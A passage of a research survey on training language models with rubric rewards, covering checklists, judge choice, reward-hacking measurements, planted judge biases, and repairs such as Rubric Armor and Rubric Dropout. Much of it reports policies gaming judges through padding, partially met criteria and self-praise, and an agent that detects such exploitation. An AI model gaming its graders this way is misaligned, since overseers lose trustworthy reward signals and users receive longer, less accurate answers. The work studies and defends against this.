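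A sample from the science data shows how a rubric can introduce an error that the reference answer doesn't contain. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. No such substance exists, and the word is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol. The model expanded this into seven criteria, one of which requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work.

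That criterion is "important", so it accounts for 0.7 of a total weight of 5.3, or 13% of the reward. A sensible judge might accept an explanation of emulsifiers, but a strict one would mark down an answer that questioned the word and reward one that invented an explanation. This is a specification error, so a judge who applied the criterion perfectly would enforce the error.

### Checklists for following instructions

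Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a similar method in the same month, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Their checklists covered users' everyday instructions instead of expert questions and were written without reference answers. For each of 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations, they had small models write answers of varying quality, then asked a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to list the ways an answer could fail and weight each one from 0 to 100.

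The same large model then scored pairs of new answers on every item. Because its scores varied, the researchers averaged 25 of them for each item. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They used the weighted total to choose the better answer in each pair. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO. The policy therefore received only a binary preference for each pair, although that preference was based on item-by-item scores.

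They compared this with preference labels from Skywork, a leading reward model, and from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Skywork reward model | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
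| FollowBench, share of requirements met | 82.6 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only signal that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The last two columns best isolate the checklist's effect because they use the same judge, and the checklist did better every time. It may have helped the judge tell good responses from bad ones. In one example, the judge scored two translations of a greeting into Spanish, one correct and the other a jumble of several languages. It gave both 100 points without the checklist, but 95.2 and 0 with it.

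The claim in the paper's title is harder to defend, because Skywork did better on both benchmarks that compare whole answers, leading by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. The three benchmarks where checklists did better measure whether an answer meets a set of stated requirements, which is close to what the policy was trained to do. Bansal, Dang and Grover found the same pattern with ratings and rankings.

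Checklists were also worse than Skywork at predicting which answer people had preferred. They scored 80.7% to Skywork's 89.9% on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, and 71.4% to 93.0% on the safety questions. Yet training on checklists improved instruction following more than training on Skywork did. A reward's agreement with people's choices is therefore an unreliable guide to what happens when a policy trains on it. Viswanathan and colleagues do not propose checklists as a substitute for safety training.

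The source of the criteria mattered here too. When the large model wrote checklists from the instructions alone, the trained policy met every requirement on 72.8% of FollowBench prompts, compared with 75.3% when the model was also given sample answers. Gunjal and colleagues also got better rubrics by giving the rubric writer more than the prompt, but they used a good answer, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues used mostly flawed ones. In early experiments, some policies satisfied their checklists by outlining an answer instead of giving it, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct response in a suitable style.

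### From general principles to widespread use

AI judges were given written criteria before developers began writing rubrics for single prompts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels of harmful answers with a language model's choices between pairs of answers, guided by about ten general principles. Those choices trained the preference model that supplied the reward. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a document that also explains the reasons for them, while keeping firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. It argues that models can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. Rubric developers have mostly moved the other way, towards criteria specific enough for a judge to answer yes or no.

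By late 2026, large developers were using rubrics beyond research experiments. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the training or data preparation of four Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. Companies often only partly describe these practices, so it is hard to tell how much the rubrics contribute.

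Researchers have also adapted rubrics for agents that search for information and write reports, a task with no single correct answer. *Dr.Credit* (2026) starts from Gunjal and colleagues' weighted average. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) grades each criterion from 0 to 4 and bases half of the total reward on the rubric and the rest on format, citations and use of the search tool. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model researches the topic before it writes the criteria. The policy can write its own rubrics this way, and these gave the best overall results after three rounds.

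Some developers still use preferences to grade certain qualities. In Step-Audio-R1.5, an audio model described by Shan and Shao, rubrics cover content and whether the model remembers earlier instructions, while comparisons between answers cover tone and naturalness. Other researchers have studied how the choice of judge affects training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses Gunjal and colleagues' science data and changes only the judge, so any difference between the trained policies comes from the grading.

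*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the largest change to the standard method. For tasks that a program can't check, its developers replaced reward models that return a single number with rubric-guided training data and used the policy itself as the judge. Reinforcement learning improved its answers and its grading together. The developers say this gives robust scores and needs few human labels. Because the same network writes and grades the answers, a mistaken belief that leads it to a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer.

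## How trained models exploited rubric rewards

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. It can exploit judgement error by learning what the judge wrongly accepts, or exploit specification error by satisfying criteria that leave out something important. The score alone doesn't show which error was exploited. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure the two separately. Their team at Scale AI included three of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*.

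### Changing the judge and removing the rubric

To measure judgement error, the researchers held the prompts, answers and rubrics fixed and changed only the judge. One model graded answers during training, and three stronger *reference judges* (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded them. If the training judge decides that an answer meets a criterion and the reference judges decide that it doesn't, the rubric can't explain the difference, because all the judges used the same one.

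The reference judges compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's twice, once with the rubric and once without, to measure specification error. If the rubric changes which answer careful judges prefer, it departs from their own view of quality. That counts as specification error only if their view is closer to the target than the rubric is.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a public dataset. In each domain they ran the training twice, changing only the judge. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was the strong one. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains. GPT-4o-mini was a realistic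 choice for the weak judge, since Gunjal and colleagues had used it as their judge.

### Credit for criteria the answer did not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues compared saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, 25 training steps apart. Their *exploitation rate* covers the criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. It is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

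$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all test prompts, that the training judge newly credits at checkpoint $t$. The subset $R_t$ contains the criteria that all three reference judges reject, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day for back pain, and the rubric has five criteria.

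| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Reference judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about stomach bleeding and kidney damage | 5 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the pain persists | 3 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Suggests another painkiller | 2 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Says to take ibuprofen with food | 4 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
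| Gives the maximum daily dose | 5 | No | No | 0 of 3 |

The training judge has newly credited three criteria, with a total weight of 10. All three reference judges reject the one about bleeding and kidney damage, which has a weight of 5, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The credit for taking ibuprofen with food is also wrong, but the rate excludes it because it isn't new. The credit for suggesting another painkiller doesn't count as wrong because one reference judge accepts it.

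On 300 test prompts in each domain, the choice of training judge made a large difference.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the reference judges' scores had levelled off, which random mistakes by the judge alone would not cause. Such mistakes could still explain a rising rate, because they make up more of the new credits as real improvement slows. The policy did make real progress first. In the medical run, its score from the reference judges rose from 25% to about 38% before slipping to 36%.

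Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models earned higher scores from the reference judges, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The training judges differed more than an ordinary accuracy test would have predicted. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B over the course of training, but its macro-F1 was only 4 to 6 points lower when measured against medical and scientific experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers.

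The errors that remained under GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret. It scored 80.2 in the medical expert test, within the reference judges' range of 79.7 to 80.9, so it may sometimes be right when it disagrees with them. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because all three reference judges must reject a criterion, but three language models can also make the same mistake.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of criteria that the training judge credits but one stronger judge rejects. This includes old mistakes as well as new ones, so it shows how much error has accumulated but doesn't isolate the effect of the latest training steps.

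### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each one, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples below are invented and use the ibuprofen question.

| Judge's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Text that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Warns about stomach bleeding and kidney damage | "Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding." |
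| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | States that people should not exceed 1,200 mg a day without medical advice | "Follow the instructions on the packet." |
| Accepts something related but less precise | 29.4% | Explains that ibuprofen can weaken the heart protection from low-dose aspirin | "Ibuprofen can interact with other medicines." |

The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the mistakes reflect general weaknesses of checking answers against rubrics, not quirks of one model. However, the same two models explained and sorted every case, which could have made the judges' mistakes look more alike than they were.

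Partial credit also comes partly from how the rubric is written. If the warning about bleeding and kidney damage were split into two criteria, the judge would have no half-met requirement to accept.

### The decline on HealthBench

HealthBench served as a check because it used different rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

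Because the judge was weak, the later part of training undid some of the earlier progress, but most of the gain remained. This is mildly reassuring about Gunjal and colleagues' results, which also depended on GPT-4o-mini. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it can miss whatever rubrics in general leave out.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then measure how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

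$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

$\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token when the rubric is in the prompt, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the same average without it. If these are −0.8 and −1.2, the gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about two thirds as likely without the rubric ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$). As the policy learns to meet rubrics without seeing them, the gap moves towards zero.

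The answers written with the rubric are a good standard of comparison because the policy can already follow criteria it is shown. The reference judges gave the untrained medical model 75% with the rubric in its prompt and 25% without it. Without the rubric, no checkpoint of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini scored above 38%.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the reference scores. GPT-4o-mini's own scores were highest at or near the end of every run, so they couldn't be used to detect this change.

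The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, though. If a rubric rewards padding, a policy that learns to pad its answers unprompted will close the gap. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but the policy's answers got worse in other ways.

### When a well-applied rubric favours the worse answer

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of 500 prompts when they had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Adding the rubric switched the majority's preference from the untrained model to the trained one on 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie.

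The judges without the rubric also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better training judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. The science run with GPT-OSS-120B was the best of the four, but its trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

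These results depend on treating judgement without a rubric as the better guide to quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) provides some support for this. On legal tasks, it found that direct comparisons recovered known differences in quality better than rubrics did, though partly because quality was associated with length.

The instructions for judging without a rubric weren't neutral either. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to rate concision and relevance before giving an overall score, and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many users would agree with that standard, but it directly penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training produced.

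Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found that the wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. One of their policies, trained on a modified rubric reward, beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical prompts under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and on 88.6% under another set. They didn't report how ordinary rubric training performed under the second set, so we don't know whether its losses would also disappear.

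### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics by having a language model classify 12,956 criteria. *Presence-based criteria* reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. *Absence-based criteria* reward it for avoiding something, such as a contradiction or an invented claim. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

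A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way it might be false, padded or off topic, so adding relevant-looking material usually raises the score. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

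The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The policy met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% after. Yet the judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly less safe than before.

Mahmoud and colleagues also followed the same prompts through training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer ($r = 0.53$) and to contain more false claims ($r = 0.20$), but the proportion of their claims that were false was no different. The extra errors seem to have come from making more claims, each with about the same chance of being wrong.

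Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and suggest changing the weights as a direct test. Ryu and colleagues did this, using a language model to increase the weights of absence-based criteria. The trained model's win rate against the untrained one rose only from 3.1% to 8.5% on medical prompts, and fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. The balance of weights therefore explains little of the problem. Missing criteria may explain more, because raising weights can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

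*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem instead to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy, less important ones. When the researchers left the wording of every medical criterion unchanged but gave credit only when an answer met a whole group of them, they recovered about a third of the loss in quality. Reweighting the criteria recovered none of it, and cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. So some of the specification error comes from how the reward combines the criteria, not from what they omit.

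### Repeating the experiment

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of policy, judge and domain only once, so some of the differences they found could be due to chance. Their main policy was also small, and language models supplied nearly all the verdicts. Later experiments address some of these weaknesses.

Ryu and colleagues used the same base model and rubric dataset with a different training judge. The trained model won only 3.1% of medical comparisons and 38.6% of scientific ones when judged under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for judging without a rubric. Its medical answers averaged 9,195 characters, compared with 2,432 before training. In one example, a user asked whether allergies can cause coughing. The trained model answered, signed off as "Qwen" and then kept writing. It did this three times, repeating much of its advice about antihistamines and cough suppressants.

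*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* covers two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with three training runs for each method. After medical rubric training, the 4B model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A language model still did the grading, but physicians had decided what counted as a good answer, so this is stronger evidence than a model's general preference.

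The same researchers also had two models judge pairs of answers in four domains without using a rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained 4B model's answer.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated medical answers worse and writing better after rubric training. Their verdicts on science were nearly opposite, so the preference of a single judge working without a rubric is weak evidence there. The harm in medicine is well supported, but it does not extend to every use of rubrics.

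Bansal and colleagues found another counterexample in their search system. Two judges without the rubric scored answers slightly higher when the system's policy was trained with the rubric than when the system was trained only on search results. In one setting, the average rose from 0.743 to 0.755. The policy rewrites search queries, so it may have less opportunity to pad the answer a user sees.

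### Planting a bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't know in advance which mistakes a policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the mistakes themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's rubric score:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

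A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. If the feature is self-praise, an answer with a rubric score of 0.6 that praises itself gets 1.1 and beats an answer that scores 0.9 without self-praise. The policy trains on the biased score, while the researchers track the ordinary one separately.

Researchers tested four biases: favouring particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. They planted each one separately in two tasks, instruction following and health advice, and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

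Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the biased score had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also used an odds ratio to measure whether the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well, and below 1 means it was less common.

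| Task | Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

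In both tasks, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces such features along with the good answers, so the policy produces them more often and receives the bonus. The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs. The ratios are imprecise, since repeating the health-advice run on particular words with different bonuses gave ratios from 0.79 to 0.91.

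A policy may also be less likely to exploit a preference for a feature that it rarely produces at the start of training. The policy never exploited the preference for blessing phrases in instruction following or for a fixed format in health advice. Wang and colleagues think that it produced these too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, and that it might have learned to exploit the bonus with longer training.

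Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly, except with the fixed format. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. A bias therefore spreads more slowly when the favoured feature is hard for the policy to produce.

A smaller bonus delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. When the bonus rewarded particular words in health advice, exploitation began at step 70 with a bonus of 1, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. Real judges may have subtler biases, and the experiments don't show whether a policy would ignore a small enough bias.

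Self-praise did the most harm but took the longest to appear, so a short trial run could miss this kind of bias. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without the bonus and fell to 23.7 with it.

Because CHERRL records when exploitation begins, Wang and colleagues could also test ways of detecting it. They built an agent that searches training logs for suspicious changes without seeing the ordinary score or the planted bias. Its best version detected exploitation in all six runs and estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that checked fixed samples of the policy's reasoning and answers missed three of the six. Every run in this comparison contained exploitation, so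 the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

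## Attempts to repair rubric rewards

Most proposed repairs change the rubric's criteria to reduce specification error. Others keep the rubric and change how training uses it. In both cases, the choice of judge for evaluating the results matters, because a policy that has learned to score well with one judge may also score well with a similar one.

### Adding criteria during training

Since rubric writers can't foresee every fault, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while the policy trains. Each training step has four stages:

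1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria.
3. A model merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight to add to the human-written rubric.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers against the longer rubric, and GRPO updates the policy.

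One of their examples asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer gets full marks even if it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. It earns nothing extra for saying that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues consider a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks. But the reaction is not specific to carbon dioxide, since sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Comparing answers can show what a rubric leaves out, but adding a criterion can introduce a new specification error.

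Rezaei and colleagues prove a limit on how far missing criteria can mislead training. Let $g_U$ be the average training update under the true reward and $g_R$ the average update under the rubric. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\right]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. If those criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, adding the one with weight 5 halves the limit. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and that the judge's verdicts are correct. It does not cover adding a criterion that doesn't belong in the true reward, such as one rewarding the false claim about limewater.

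Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval when trained with this method, compared with 46.4% when trained on the human-written rubrics alone. After a correction for answer length, the win rates were 30.4% and 28.0%, so longer answers probably account for much of the uncorrected gain. Comparing answers in pairs did help, since showing o3-mini one answer at a time gave an uncorrected win rate of only 48.1%.

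The new method also scored higher when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from a different company than the training judge. The policy's win rate on held-out everyday prompts was 68.2%, up from 62.2%. Human annotators graded answers to 1,000 prompts to help the researchers choose a training judge, but the results for the trained policies came from models and answer keys. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the gain was 1.9 points, or about four questions.

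*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics to train an agent that searches for information and writes reports with citations. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes initial criteria, which stay in the rubric throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's searches and answers for a question and adds criteria for strengths or faults that the rubric misses. The method then deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those on which scores varied most.

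The initial search makes the criteria more specific. When a model wrote rubrics from memory, 22% of the criteria stated what the answer should contain instead of just naming a topic, compared with 56% when it had search results. A judge can check a specific fact more easily than whether an answer adequately "discusses benchmarks".

In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues showed that evolving rubrics can catch an unexpected fault. They trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, with one initial criterion about citing the first paper in the field. Some answers contained unrequested Python code. The evolving rubric began to penalise irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer than under a fixed rubric.

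In the full system, reinforcement learning raised the average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the evolving criteria. In a separate comparison, removing them lowered the average by at most 2 points, although the difference was still growing when the comparison ended.

The benchmarks use criteria that people wrote or checked, so they are a fairly independent test of the rubrics. They are less independent of language-model judgement, because models still do the grading. Shao and colleagues also found that the runs with the highest training reward did not always score best on the benchmarks. They suspect the policy learned preferences specific to the training judge. Adding criteria can't remove this problem if the same judge applies them.

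### Testing a rubric before training

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward needs to be most accurate among the best answers. The usual training objective weights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 gains about 3,000 times as much weight as one with a score of 0.2. Misranking two top answers therefore changes what the policy will write, while misranking two poor ones makes almost no difference. *Chasing the Tail* proposes collecting strong answers that the policy didn't write and having a language model write criteria that distinguish them.

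This helps a rubric separate good answers from excellent ones, but a policy can also find bad answers that get full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for those answers before training begins. Their method starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
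2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a second judge, which can't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The first judge confirms that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a criterion about the city's location. That criterion would still miss a false population figure.

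Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by measuring how often each one gave the better of two answers a higher score, and then by using them to train policies. The last two columns are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Rubric | Better answer scored higher, average of nine test sets | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | HealthBench-Hard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 28.9% | 28.9% |
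| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% | 30.2% | 29.6% |
| Refined by comparing strong answers | 74.0% | 31.9% | 30.0% |
| Attacked and repaired | 77.1% | 33.6% | 32.2% |

The method needed the attacker to write deliberately bad answers. Accuracy on the nine test sets was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but weren't deliberately bad. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

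The test of the rubrics themselves is fairly independent, because one of its benchmarks, JudgeBench, uses pairs with one objectively correct answer. On that benchmark, the repairs raised accuracy by 11.5 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the rubrics. When GLM-5.1, a stronger model, wrote them, rubrics written directly from the prompt scored 85.4%, and the repairs added only 0.9 points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving a weaker model more chances to work out the right answer.

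The evidence from trained policies is less independent because GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers during training and GPT-4.1, from the same model family, graded the results. As in Gunjal and colleagues' test, using physicians' criteria doesn't rule out weaknesses in the judging. Yang and colleagues call their results "indirect evidence" that the method reduces reward hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they did not regrade answers throughout training with an unrelated judge.

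The method uses the same language model as the attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault the model doesn't detect can survive every round. If the model misclassifies a good answer as bad, the repair can make the rubric worse.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric unchanged but removes a random subset of its criteria from the reward at each training step. If $S$ is the set of criteria that remain, an answer's reward is the weighted share of them that it meets:

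$$r_S = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

The weights $w_j$ and the judge's verdicts $c_j$ are the same as in an ordinary rubric reward. The method scores every answer to a prompt on the same subset of criteria, so GRPO can still compare the answers. The subset always has at least three criteria.

Suppose a user asks whether daily ibuprofen is safe for back pain, and the rubric has five criteria of equal weight:

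1. Is well organised
2. Warns about stomach bleeding
3. Gives the maximum daily dose
4. Advises seeing a doctor if the pain persists
5. Warns about taking it with low-dose aspirin

The policy's usual answer meets the second and third criteria. The policy could get a higher reward by adding a tidy summary, which meets the first criterion regardless of its content, or by adding the missing medical advice. The table shows what happens if training drops two criteria at each step.

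| Answer | Criteria met | Score on full rubric | Steps on which it beats the usual answer | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 2, 3 | 0.4 | – | – |
| With a tidy summary | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.2 |
| With more medical advice | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.4 |

The summary earns no extra reward on the 40% of steps when training drops the first criterion. The medical advice goes unrewarded only on the 10% of steps when training drops both the fourth and fifth criteria. Dropout therefore gives the policy a less steady reward for a trick that satisfies only one criterion.

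But the trick's average reward stays the same. The first criterion remains 60% of the time, and it then counts for a third of the score instead of a fifth, so its average weight is still a fifth. *Rubric Dropout* proves a general version of this result: before GRPO's final scaling, dropout doesn't change the relative size of the answers' average leads. It does add noise, which is greatest when a lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition about why the method works, not an established explanation.

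Suppose the answer also says it is fine to combine ibuprofen with naproxen, a similar painkiller. This advice is dangerous, but none of the five criteria mentions it, so the answer loses no points for it under any of the ten ways to keep three criteria out of five. Dropout can't add a missing criterion, and it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes either. If the judge accepts "may interact with other medicines" as a warning about aspirin, it will do so whenever the fifth criterion is kept.

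The researchers tested dropout with a judge from a different company. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded answers to benchmark questions with unfamiliar criteria. The *proxy–gold gap* is the training judge's score minus Claude's. *Overclaim* is the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the peak.

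| Measure | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, about half dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's score at its peak | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude's score late in training | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Proxy–gold gap (points) | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. By step 600, the science policy's score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about ten points better than continuing with dropout. But a developer would need a second judge, or a signal like Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap, to know when to stop.

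The gains in medicine may be due to chance. The researchers repeated dropout training only for the 4-billion-parameter medical model. One run scored 26.2%, 3 points above ordinary training, and the other scored 23.1%, almost the same as ordinary training. The 7-point gain in science is larger than the difference between those two runs, but it comes from a single run of each method.

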